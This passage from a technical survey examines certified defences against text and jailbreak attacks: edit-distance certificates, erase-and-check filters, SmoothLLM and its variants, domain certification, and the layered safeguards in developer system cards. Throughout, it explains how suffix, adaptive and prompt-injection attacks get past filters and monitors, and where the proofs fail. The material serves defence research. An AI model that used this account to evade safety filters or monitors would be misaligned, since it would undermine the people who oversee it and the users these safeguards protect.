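Both limits depend only on the vote shares, the lengths of the two texts and the length of their longest common subsequence, so the certifier doesn't need to list the altered texts. For each radius, it checks every way to divide that number of edits among insertions, deletions and substitutions (66 ways for ten edits). It increases the radius until one of these combinations fails. The printed algorithm returns the radius that failed, but the accompanying explanation says it returns the previous one, which is the sound choice.

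The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude, measured by the number of texts inside the certified region of the median test example. Each extra edit to a text of a few hundred words multiplies that number by roughly ten million, because the attacker can choose among hundreds of positions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 words. Thirty orders of magnitude therefore correspond to only about four more edits. In the CERT-ED results for spam, going from a radius of six to a radius of ten added 28 orders of magnitude. Most of the extra texts are nonsense that no attacker would send.

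The mean certified radius is easier to interpret, and it rose by more than 50% on average across the datasets. The gains were largest for long texts. On Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, the basic version raised the mean radius from 0.75 to 0.99, but the number of texts in the median certified region fell slightly compared with CERT-ED. The smoothed classifiers were 11 to 13 percentage points less accurate on these reviews than the ordinary one, which scored 69.3%.

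### Treating an edit as a rearrangement

Text-CRS (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) handles changes in length differently. It represents a text as a fixed number of slots, each holding one word's embedding, with padding in the unused slots at the end. An attack changes some embeddings and then rearranges the slots. To delete a word, the attacker turns it into padding and moves it to the end. To insert one, the attacker turns a slot at the end into the new word and moves it into place. Reordering a sentence needs only the rearrangement, whereas under edit distance moving a single word counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion.

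Smoothing has to cover both parts of the attack. Text-CRS shuffles the slots at random and also blanks some of them or adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings. The resulting certificate has two radii, one limiting the total distance the slots move and the other limiting the change to the embeddings.

Huang and colleagues argue that these certificates cover almost no ordinary edits. Deleting the first word of a 20-word text moves the other 19 words one slot each and the deleted word's slot 19 places, for a total movement of 38. If the text fills all 20 slots, the certificate covers a total movement of at most 20, even when the vote is unanimous. In general, deleting the first of n words gives a total movement of 2(n − 1), which is more than n when the text has more than two words. Huang and colleagues therefore call the edit-distance radius vacuous and left Text-CRS out of their experiments.

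They have a competing method, and their conclusion holds for the worst case. A deletion near the end of the text moves few slots and can stay within the limit. The calculation also assumes that the text has no padding. If the model had 256 slots for the same 20 words, the movement would still be 38, but the limit could be as high as 256. The objection is harder to avoid for insertions, because the certified change to the embeddings was smaller than the distance between the two most dissimilar words. The certificate therefore can't cover an arbitrary new word, wherever the attacker puts it.

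### A certificate from a single run

All the methods above rely on sampled votes. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses a Lipschitz bound instead. Its method, LipsLev, applies to convolutional classifiers that read text one character at a time.

Let G be the most a single edit can change the margin between the leading label and a rival. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down, for whichever rival gives the smallest result. If the margin is 2.4 and G is 1, the certificate covers two edits. Computing the radius takes only one run of the classifier and no sampling.

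It is hard to find a G that holds when an edit changes the input's length. Edit distance works for the characters at the input, but the layers inside the network produce lists of vectors, which rarely match exactly. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore use an extension of edit distance called the ERP distance. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its magnitude to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them, so two lists can be close even if one has an extra item near the start.

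Convolutional networks suit this distance because they apply the same filters at every position. If an attacker inserts a character, the filters produce new outputs only where their windows overlap the edit. Later outputs stay the same but shift by one place, which doesn't affect the scores because the last step adds up the outputs over all positions.

To calculate G, Abad Rocamora and colleagues multiply one number for each stage of the network. For the embeddings, it is the larger of two values, the length of the longest embedding and the greatest distance between any two. For a convolutional layer, it is the sum of the sizes of the filter's weights at each position in its window. For the final scores, it is the size of the difference between the two labels' weights. They train the network to keep the product at 1.

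On AG News, LipsLev's certified accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. These figures are low because G has to hold for every possible text, so it treats each edit as if the attacker had found the most damaging character and every layer had amplified the change as much as possible. In return, certification was four to seven orders of magnitude faster than with existing methods, and LipsLev was the only method compared that could certify more than one edit. Like other Lipschitz methods, it doesn't extend directly to standard transformers.

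### What counts as one edit

LipsLev counts edits in characters, the text experiments with random deletion count them in words, and the malware experiments count them in bytes. A radius has no clear meaning without its unit. Replacing "good" with "awful" is one word edit but five character edits. One word edit can also replace "good" with any string that contains no spaces, however long.

The number of character edits doesn't determine the number of word edits. A hundred typing errors in one long word are a single word edit, but adding one space to turn "wonderful" into "wonder ful" is two, a substitution and an insertion. Removing the space from "very good" also takes two. No single character edit takes more than two word edits, so a certificate for r word edits covers at least r/2 character edits, rounded down. At least half of AG News texts have a CERT-ED radius of two words, which covers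 any single character edit. LipsLev certified 38.80% against one character edit, although its certificates have no sampling error.

A language model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, usually treats common words as single tokens and builds rarer strings from pieces. It might read "recommend" as one token but split the misspelling "recomend" into "rec", "om" and "end". The missing character then causes three token edits, a substitution and two insertions. A certificate for two token edits wouldn't cover this typo. Replacing one letter with another can also change the number of tokens, so a certificate that covers only token substitutions can fail on a simple misspelling.

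CERT-ED and AdaptDel avoid this problem by splitting the text at spaces, deleting whole words and joining the rest into a string before passing it to the model's tokenizer. The tokenizer is then part of the classifier, and the proof holds for any classifier. The certificate counts changes to words, so it doesn't matter how many tokens each change affects.

The same procedure could delete characters instead of words, and Huang and colleagues say this would give valid certificates for character edits. But deleting 90% of the characters in "the film was good" leaves one or two letters, and even a long review would be reduced to scattered letters. Deleting whole words at least keeps the remaining ones readable. For malware, Huang and colleagues also tested a larger unit, grouping bytes into machine instructions so that inserting a whole instruction counts as one edit. The best unit matches how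 attackers make changes and still lets the classifier recognise what remains.

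## Certifying generated text instead of a label

A chatbot can word the same answer in countless ways, so a useful certificate has to cover a yes-or-no property of the reply, such as whether it is harmful, and not its exact text. A second program, called a judge, checks each reply for that property. Together, the chatbot and the judge form a classifier with two labels, so the proofs for random masking and random deletion apply, because they hold for any classifier.

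*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to models that accept images as well as text. The judge can sort replies into harmful and harmless, or into the commands a service robot can carry out. The paper's theory relates the certified radius to the number of samples, provided the judge's error rate stays below a known limit.

A guaranteed majority is worth less for a chatbot than for a classifier. Suppose the judge finds 99% of the replies to masked copies of a prompt harmless, and an attack can affect 30% of the copies. At least 69% of the replies stay harmless, and a classifier needs only a majority to keep its label. But if the chatbot answers each request from one random copy, up to 31% of its replies could be harmful, and an attacker who asks ten times has up to a 98% chance of getting at least one. The chatbot can instead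 generate a reply to every copy, take a vote, and return a reply that agrees with the majority. This multiplies the computation by the number of copies, and the returned reply is harmless only if the judge was right about it.

### Judging harm

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies of jailbreaks searched each reply for certain phrases, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) still does this to measure attacks. It counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a fixed list of phrases typical of refusals, even if the reply rambles and helps nobody.

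Most researchers now use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues call this circular, because attackers can fool the judge as well as the model it is judging. Judges don't always agree with people, and people without expertise can't always tell whether dangerous instructions would work. If a developer filters replies with a model similar to the judge, the two will tend to miss the same harmful replies, and the defence will get a near-perfect score.

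A certificate that relies on a judge can be a valid proof, but only about the judge's verdicts. To avoid this, researchers could certify a property with an exact definition. Chen and colleagues consider one such property, that the reply doesn't begin with "sure". Many automated attacks search for prompts that make a chatbot start its reply that way. A proof would stop those attacks, but it wouldn't cover attacks that aim for a different opening.

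### Why jailbreaks have no natural radius

For image classifiers, the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier should answer "dog". Researchers therefore limit the attacker to changes small enough to keep the correct label the same. Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks have no comparable limit, because a chatbot should never produce harmful output, whatever the prompt. The attacker has no reason to stay near any particular text. Known jailbreaks use role play, social engineering, strings of gibberish, very long prompts and large numbers of random variants, and no measure of distance between texts groups all of these together.

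A perturbation set for film reviews can wrongly include texts that should have a different label, such as a review in which "hardly" has replaced "highly". A rule against harmful output avoids this problem because no prompt justifies breaking it, so any set of prompts is a fair test of a chatbot's replies. However, any set of practical size leaves out almost all the prompts an attacker could use.

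The same difficulty arises if a certificate concerns the prompt instead of the reply. Many proposed defences use a filter that blocks harmful prompts. "How do I steal a car?" is one word away from "How do I sell a car?", so a filter certified to block the first question after any one-word change must also block the second.

### A limit that holds for every prompt

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) limits the probability of off-topic replies from chatbots with a narrow job, such as customer support. The limit holds for any prompt, so the certificate doesn't need a radius.

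Their system uses a second, smaller language model, the guide, which learns only from on-topic text and never sees the user's prompt. Write L(y | x) for the probability that the chatbot gives reply y to prompt x, and G(y) for the probability that the guide produces the same text. The system draws a reply from the chatbot and accepts it only if

L(y | x) ≤ c × G(y),

where c is a tolerance that grows with the length of the reply. If the reply fails, the system draws again, and after T failures it declines to answer.

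The system returns a reply y only if it passes the test, which means its probability on one draw was at most c × G(y). Over T draws, the probability of returning y is therefore at most T × c × G(y). This limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so no prompt can raise it. For a reply of 50 tokens and a tolerance that doubles with each token, c is about 10¹⁵. If the guide gives an off-topic reply a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and T is 3, the system returns that reply with a probability of at most about 3 × 10⁻²⁵.

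That limit applies to one exact text. An attacker usually needs only one of a vast number of off-topic replies, so limiting the chance of getting any of them means adding up their individual limits. In this example, the total is below 1 only if the guide's combined probability for all off-topic replies of that length is below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The system also has to reject good answers to which the guide assigns very low probability. The method also needs a narrow topic. For a general-purpose chatbot, which discusses chemistry, crime and medicine every day, "off-topic" is a poor substitute for "harmful".

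### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a prompt filter against insertions. Its method, erase-and-check, works because inserting text leaves the original request intact, so erasing exactly the inserted tokens recovers the request.

Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt and on every version made by erasing up to d tokens that an attacker might have added. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If the filter flags a harmful request in its original form, erase-and-check will also block that request with up to d added tokens, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. This holds however the attacker chose the tokens.

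The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. If the added tokens form a suffix, the program needs only d + 1 checks. If they form one block anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, the number grows in proportion to n × d, and for k blocks it grows like (nd)ᵏ. If they can be scattered individually, it grows like nᵈ. The table gives the counts for a prompt of 50 tokens, including any added tokens.

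| Position of the added tokens | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 6 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the end | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| one block anywhere | 148 | 286 | 811 |
| scattered | 20,876 | 18 million | about 10¹⁴ |

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests that many jailbreak studies use. As filters, they tried Llama 2, a general language model instructed to classify prompts, and DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT that they trained for the task. Llama 2 recognised 92% of the original requests as harmful, and DistilBERT recognised all 120 in its test set. These figures are also the certified accuracies, because the proof guarantees that if the filter detects a request, the method will detect all the extended versions of it. When the DistilBERT filter was used alone, an automated attack reduced its detection rate to zero with a suffix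 of only 12 tokens.

The certified accuracy is the same for every d because it doesn't reflect the drawbacks of a larger d. One drawback is more false alarms. A safe prompt gets through only if the filter accepts every shortened version of it, and the filter might flag "How do I kill", a fragment of "How do I kill the weeds in my lawn?" If the filter wrongly flags one safe fragment in a thousand and its errors are independent, it blocks about 2% of safe prompts with 21 checks and about 56% with 811. Real errors are less independent because the fragments overlap. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT to accept fragments of safe prompts. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check correctly passed 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster when the attacker could insert a block anywhere.

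The method can also be slow. With DistilBERT on one graphics processor, checking a prompt took 0.3 seconds when guarding against one inserted block of up to 30 tokens, but 28 seconds when guarding against six scattered tokens. The test prompts were probably short, because the time for a single block barely rose once the maximum block length, d, passed ten. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens, so the faster versions covered the insertion attacks known at that time.

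The guarantee holds only if the original request appears word for word in the prompt. If the attacker rewords or translates the request, or misspells one word, none of the shortened versions match the text that the filter recognised. The filter may still catch the new version, but the proof no longer applies. Most of the jailbreaks that Rando and colleagues describe change the request itself or surround it with far more than 20 tokens of new context.

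### Certifying a detector by random changes

Chen and colleagues consider attacks that replace tokens instead of inserting them. They instruct a language model to detect harmful prompts, run it on many randomly altered copies of a prompt, and compare the share of flagged copies with a threshold. In one version they mask each token with probability β, and in another they replace it with a random token from the vocabulary.

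The certifier computes the worst case as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items with different weights and values to pack into a bag. Each item is a possible copy z. Its weight is the probability that the original prompt produces z, and its value is the probability that the attacked prompt produces z. If the detector flags a share p of the original's copies, the flagged items have a total weight of p. The guarantee must hold whichever items these are, so the certifier finds the selection of that weight with the lowest total value. That value is a lower limit on the share of copies that the detector flags after the attack.

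The solution is to pack the items in order of value per unit of weight, starting with the lowest. With Gaussian noise on images, the same procedure gives the formula of Cohen and colleagues. With masking, a copy that shows any of the d changed tokens can't come from the attacked prompt, so it has no value and goes in first. The result has the same form as the bound for random deletion. After the attack, the detector still flags at least

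p − (1 − βᵈ)

of the copies. Chen and colleagues show that no larger guarantee is possible if p is the only thing known about the detector.

In the main experiment β is 0.1, much lower than the masking rates in the earlier sections. If an attacker changes two tokens, only 1% of the copies hide both. Even if the detector flags every copy of the original prompt, the proof guarantees only that it will flag at least 1% of the copies after the change. This is enough because the threshold is 0.0046%, so the system treats a prompt as harmful if about one copy in 22,000 is flagged. That is close to the rule in erase-and-check, where a single flagged version is enough, and far below the threshold of about 5% that Huang and colleagues used for malware.

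The results below are average radii for 50 requests from AdvBench. The last row is an estimate of the largest radius that would make sense. Chen and colleagues worked it out by hand from the number of tokens one would have to change to make each request harmless.

| Detector | Random tokens, in tokens | Masking, in tokens | Random characters, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.02 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
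| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 | 1.92 | 3.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 2.00 | 3.84 |
| Estimated sensible limit | 2.12 | 2.12 | 4.04 |

GPT-4o, a commercial model that OpenAI released in 2024, reaches an average of 2.02 tokens, or one or two words. That is about 1.5% of a 100-word question, which has roughly 130 tokens, and much less of a prompt with a long document attached, which can have thousands. Attackers normally have much more freedom, since researchers usually give automated attacks a suffix of 20 tokens, although the certificate doesn't cover added tokens.

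The small radius is partly appropriate, because AdvBench requests are short and changing three well-chosen tokens usually makes them harmless. GPT-4o's average is almost at the estimated limit, and a much larger radius would force the detector to block innocent questions. Longer prompts should allow larger radii, but the method falls well short of the limit on them. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times in one prompt, the estimated limit rose to 14.6 tokens, while the best average radius for Llama-3-8B was 6.84. They attribute most of the shortfall to the noise, which hides the words that reveal the harmful intent as often as it hides "the".

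The threshold matters even more than the length. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 10%, the average radius fell to zero. This happens with masking because only 10% of the copies hide a single changed token. By the formula, a guarantee of 10% would therefore require a unanimous vote, and no finite sample can prove that every copy would get the same label.

A low threshold also means the detector needs a lot of computation. Each certificate took a million copies of the prompt, and everyday use would need fewer but still many. If a prompt is just above the threshold of one flagged copy in 22,000, a system that tests 1,000 copies will flag none of them about 95% of the time. Safe prompts have to stay below the same threshold to pass. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using a set of harmless prompts, and they note that this doesn't measure the false-alarm rate for prompts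 in general.

### What the suffix result covers

Chen and colleagues also report an average radius of 6.41 tokens for suffix attacks, measured with Llama-3-8B, not GPT-4o. In this experiment, the attacker can't change the first ten tokens of the request. The program adds 20 copies of a padding string at the end and applies random changes to everything after the tenth token. The radius is the number of tokens after the tenth that an attacker can replace without defeating the detector, so the result doesn't mean that the detector withstands any suffix of six tokens.

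The average radius depends largely on the share of tokens that are randomly changed. With masking, it is 3.87 tokens at a rate of 10%, 6.57 at 25% and 12.35 at 50%. The formula gives 4, 7 and 14 for a unanimous vote, so the detector is close to the maximum at every rate, presumably because the first ten tokens usually reveal whether a short request is harmful. At a rate of 100% the radius is infinite, since the detector then receives only those ten tokens. Such a certificate is valid but nearly useless, because a few words at the end can turn a harmful request into a question about why the activity is dangerous, and this detector would give both the same label.

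*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses a finer measure of change. Its method keeps a random subset of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings. The certificate depends on how many tokens the attacker changed and how far each one moved in embedding space, so swapping a token for a close neighbour uses up less of the radius than swapping it for an unrelated one. Padding again turns a suffix into a set of replacements at fixed positions. The proof needs no assumption about how attacks behave. But jailbreak suffixes often consist of gibberish, which need not lie close to the padding in embedding space, so the finer measure may help least against the attacks that motivate it.

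### An error in a certificate for refusals

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) certifies whether a chatbot refuses or complies. The method makes many copies of the prompt, each of which keeps the developer's instructions and a random share of the user's tokens and hides the rest from the model. It then takes a majority vote over the model's responses. Chatbots handle such fragments badly, so Cheng and colleagues first fine-tune the model on prompts with some tokens hidden, so that it learns to infer the request from the remaining words.

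Let ρ be the probability that a copy hides every changed token. The leading answer can lose at most 1 − ρ of the vote, and its rival can gain at most the same amount, so the proof requires the leading answer's margin to exceed 2(1 − ρ). But the theorem, and the program that computes the radii, use 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by 1. With two possible answers, the theorem's condition guarantees only that the leading answer keeps more than zero votes. That would be enough for a system that refuses whenever any copy leads to a refusal, as erase-and-check does, but it isn't enough for a majority vote.

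If the program keeps 70% of the tokens, a single changed token stays visible in 70% of the copies, so ρ is 0.3 and the required margin is 1.4. No margin can exceed 1, so the correct radius is zero. Cheng and colleagues report a median radius of 8 at that setting, and an average of 14.6 in another experiment. Even their own condition allows a radius of at most 7 with the 100,000 copies they used.

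The table compares the reported medians with the largest radius that could be proved from a unanimous vote under the correct condition. The last column gives the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Share of tokens kept | Largest provable radius | Reported median radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |
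| 20% | 3 | 24 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |

A valid certificate for even one token requires hiding more than half the prompt, as it did for classifiers under RanMASK. But a classifier can often identify a news topic from a few words, while a chatbot given a tenth of an exam question can do little better than guess. The system may still be a good empirical defence. With 70% of the tokens kept, fine-tuning, masking and voting together reduced the success rate of one automated suffix attack from 84.2% to 1.2%.

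### Guarantees that depend on how attacks behave

Some papers on jailbreaks offer a different kind of guarantee, a proof that the defence works if an assumption about the attack is true. The best known is *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023). Its defence makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and sends them to the chatbot. A judge labels each reply as jailbroken or not, and the system returns a reply that matches the majority label.

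SmoothLLM relies on the fact that automated suffix attacks are fragile: their gibberish suffixes often stop working after a few random changes. Robey and colleagues assume that these suffixes are k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change. They describe this as a simplifying assumption and support it with experiments.

Under this assumption, the guarantee follows from counting how many random changes fall in the attacker's suffix. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, the last 100 of which are the suffix, and 24 characters are changed at random in each copy. The probability that at least six of the changes fall in the suffix is 97.8% for each copy. If the suffix is 6-unstable, the attack fails on each copy with at least that probability, and a majority vote over ten copies almost always blocks it.

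Read literally, the assumption is too strong. It says that no other suffix of the same length works if it differs from the first in k or more characters. Automated attacks can find many different suffixes for the same request, so for small k this is bound to be false. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, also found that it fails in practice. They changed growing numbers of characters in suffixes aimed at Llama 2, and the attacks' success rate declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. For random changes at scattered positions, their fitted curve is

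success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which levels off at about 1.3% however many characters change.

They replace the strict assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if a copy with at least k of the suffix's characters changed has at most an ε probability of jailbreaking the chatbot. On the fitted curve, the attack's success rate falls below 5% at six changed characters, so they set k to 6 and ε to 0.05. In the earlier example, each copy then defeats the attack with a probability of at least 0.978 × 0.95, or 92.9%. A majority vote over three copies defeats the attack 98.6% of the time, and a vote over ten copies does so more than 99.99% of the time.

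These percentages require ε to hold for the particular suffix an attacker uses, but the curve shows an average over many attacks. A 5% average could mean that every suffix survives 5% of the random changes, or that one suffix in twenty survives nearly all of them and the rest survive none. In the second case, voting stops 95% of attacks however many copies the system uses, instead of more than 99.99%. An attacker who knows about the defence would look for those durable suffixes.

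Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge part of this problem. They assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the random changes, and they tested only two models, each with seven billion parameters. They also found that PAIR, an attack that uses a language model to write natural-sounding prompts, needs a higher k than gibberish suffixes do. The guarantee requires new measurements for each new model or type of attack, so it can't cover an attack nobody has measured.

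Chen and colleagues give some idea of how much robustness remains without the assumption. They applied SmoothLLM's random character changes to a detector and computed certificates that hold for any replacement of characters. The average radius for GPT-4o was 3.84 characters, which is shorter than the word "steal", and even this required the very low threshold. They also attacked SmoothLLM with full knowledge of the defence, using suffixes of 20 tokens. SmoothLLM still refused 62% to 68% of the requests, depending on the model, while four defences without randomness refused almost none. But random changes make it hard for an attack program to measure its progress, so Chen and colleagues expect SmoothLLM's true robustness to be much lower.

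*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step to SmoothLLM. The system randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then corrects the copy with methods such as spell-checking, paraphrasing or translation. The chatbot then receives readable text, which should help it answer harmless questions properly.

Their theorem concerns the vote. Let α be the probability that the chatbot refuses a single disrupted and repaired copy of a jailbreak. If the system uses N copies, the majority will refuse with a probability of at least 1 − ε as long as

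α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For a 95% chance of refusal, α must be at least 0.89 with ten copies and 0.62 with a hundred. The formula is correct, but it applies to any repeated yes-or-no trial and doesn't show that α reaches the required level for a given jailbreak.

To fill this gap, Lin and colleagues assume that disrupting a share q of the prompt raises α by at least L × q, for some constant L. They call L a Lipschitz constant, although that term normally refers to a maximum rate of change and L is a minimum. Nothing in the system's design enforces this minimum. A jailbreak written in ordinary prose may keep its meaning after random damage and repair, because the repair step is meant to preserve a prompt's meaning. In that case, α could stay close to zero at every q that leaves the prompt readable.

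## What deployed chatbots use instead, and what certification would cost

In 2023, Mangal and colleagues observed that few practitioners had adopted certified defences, even though companies were deploying models that still had adversarial examples. Two years later, Cullen and colleagues still saw significant obstacles to using certificates in real applications. Both papers discuss machine learning in general. For chatbots, the best public evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards.

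### Layers of safeguards

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the most capable model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had broadly released by September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5, a competing model released in July. The table lists the main safeguards in the two cards. Some apply only to high-risk subjects such as biological weapons and hacking.

| Layer | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
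|---|---|---|
| Training | adversarial training against jailbreaks | training to refuse harmful requests |
| Checks during use | classifiers on the model's internal activity, two-stage monitor of conversations | real-time classifiers, probes for hidden instructions |
| Access | sensitive abilities reserved for vetted users | controls on who is exempt from the classifiers |
| Response to misuse | restrictions and bans on accounts, rapid fixes for jailbreaks | threat intelligence, rewards for reported flaws, rapid fixes for jailbreaks |

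OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse requests such as help breaking into a company's network. If Astra starts to comply, a classifier that monitors the model's internal computations can pause the text on the user's screen until a separate check determines whether the reply is harmful. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for biology and cybersecurity content and passes suspicious ones to a slower model, which blocks high-risk replies. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts after repeated attempts. For biology, OpenAI trains the model and the classifiers separately so that they are less likely to miss the same harmful replies.

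Neither company describes any safeguard in the table as certified, but the cards are only weak evidence that nobody uses certificates. OpenAI's chapter on safeguards summarises an internal report and leaves out details that might help attackers. A company might also have reason to keep certificates private, because Cullen and colleagues warn that attackers can use certified radii to work out where adversarial examples can't be and search elsewhere. The cards also don't cover spam or malware filters, which did better than chatbots in the certification experiments.

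Instead of certification, OpenAI's stated aim is to make universal jailbreaks, which work for many forbidden requests, slow and expensive to find. It considers it likely that some exist for any deep-learning model. For biological weapons, it worries less about a single reply that gets past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated help with many steps. For hacking, it also considers users who split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests across several accounts. Such a project could succeed even if every request in it had a valid certificate.

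### What the developers' tests measure

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Attack programs had generated those prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so the comparison favours Astra. But half of the prompts came from a program that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, so Astra can't simply have memorised that program's attacks. The test left out the classifiers, which should stop some of the attacks that got through.

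Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Attackers who adapt to a defence tend to do much better. Anthropic cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), in which stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as a line in an email telling the agent to forward the user's private messages.

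Anthropic tested Opus 5 with an attack program that improves through trial and error. The program had 200 attack attempts on each of 40 coding tasks. With extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 40 tasks. Adding probes that look for injected instructions reduced these figures to 0.18% and four tasks.

Fewer than one attempt in 500 succeeded, but a persistent attacker still succeeded on one task in ten. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know the exact task and risk detection if they keep trying. However, the attack program was trained on earlier models before being used on Opus 5. An attacker who trained against Opus 5 itself might do better.

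OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks, not counting the computation for the attack programs. The searchers could read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which ordinary users can't. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attack software, and OpenAI then added countermeasures. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

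### The cost of a vote

Randomized smoothing would multiply the number of model runs for each message by the number of altered copies. Take random deletion with p = 0.9 and a threshold of one half, and suppose that all n copies get the same label. The label's true share of the vote could still be below 100%, because the sample may have missed the copies that would get another label. If the true share is μ, the chance of n matching labels is μⁿ. Setting this to 0.001 gives the lower limit at 99.9% confidence:

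μ ≥ 0.001^(1/n).

The deletion bound then gives the number of word edits.

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower limit on vote share | Certified edits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.1% | 0 |
| 100 | 93.3% | 5 |
| 217 | 96.9% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 6 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 6 |

Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 1,000 takes 900 more runs and certifies one more edit. 217 copies are enough to certify six edits, and no number of copies certifies a seventh at this deletion rate. Larger samples help more when the vote isn't unanimous. If 95% of the copies agree, 100 copies certify four edits and 1,000 certify five.

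The same formula helps compare a certificate with a test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, with one attempt at each, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 5.2% at the same level of confidence. But attackers don't choose their methods at random, so nobody can calculate a reliable limit from the test. A certifier can calculate one because it generates the random copies itself.

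A company could save computation by taking the vote without calculating a certificate each time, but it would still need many copies. The proof applies to an infinitely large vote, and an attack near the edge of the certified radius can leave the correct label with a slim majority. In the earlier example with a 95% vote share, five edits can reduce the label's share to 54%. A sample of 100 copies then gives it a majority only about 76% of the time, so an attacker who can retry will soon succeed. With 1,000 copies, that rises to more than 99%.

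Random deletion takes less computation than you'd expect from the number of runs, because each copy keeps only about a tenth of the words. Reading 100 such copies takes roughly as much computation as reading the full text ten times. Masked copies are as long as the original, so reading each one takes as much computation as reading the full text. If the vote is about the chatbot's replies, the system also has to generate a full reply to every copy.

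Cullen and colleagues note that the copies can run in parallel, which reduces the waiting time if the company has enough processors. The total computation stays the same, and it has been a burden even in research. According to Mangal and colleagues, researchers usually test smoothing on only 1% of the standard ImageNet test images, because certifying all of them would take too long.

Developers do use some safeguards that require a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a "significant compute cost" for monitoring every outside use of Astra that involves tools, to catch the model taking actions its user didn't authorise. But a lot of work also goes into making safeguards use less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that is about as robust as an earlier classifier but has 5.4 times less computational overhead. It then reduces the overhead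 further with linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to numbers the chatbot has already computed while processing the text.

Such probes are a poor fit for smoothing. A probe adds little computation because the chatbot has to process the message anyway, but smoothing would require running the chatbot again on every altered copy. A small separate filter would work better. If the filter used a thousandth of the computation that the chatbot spends on a message, checking 1,000 full-length copies would double the total computation. Deleting 90% of the words from each copy would reduce the increase to about 10%. A company could probably afford that, although the certificate would cover only a few edits to prompts that the filter already recognises.

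### Accuracy on ordinary requests

Smoothing also makes a filter less accurate on unaltered text. CERT-ED lost several points of accuracy on film reviews but almost none on spam emails, so how much accuracy a chatbot filter loses depends on whether harmful prompts are more like reviews or spam. A long message about building a weapon may contain many revealing words, as spam does, but a one-line request, like a short review, may depend on a single word.

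Even a small loss would matter to developers. In OpenAI's biology tests, the share of harmless requests that the model accepted fell from 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.8% for Astra, which OpenAI describes in the system card as a slight regression. A service that handles a million harmless messages a day would block 10,000 more of them for each extra percentage point of false alarms. OpenAI also warns users that Astra's safeguards may sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to hacking.

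If the chatbot had to answer from altered copies of the prompt, the loss would be much greater, as Cheng and colleagues found when they hid most of each exam question. A company could instead use the copies only to decide whether to answer, then let the chatbot reply to the full prompt. That would preserve the quality of its answers, but the certificate would cover only the decision to answer, not the reply.

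### Streaming and long conversations

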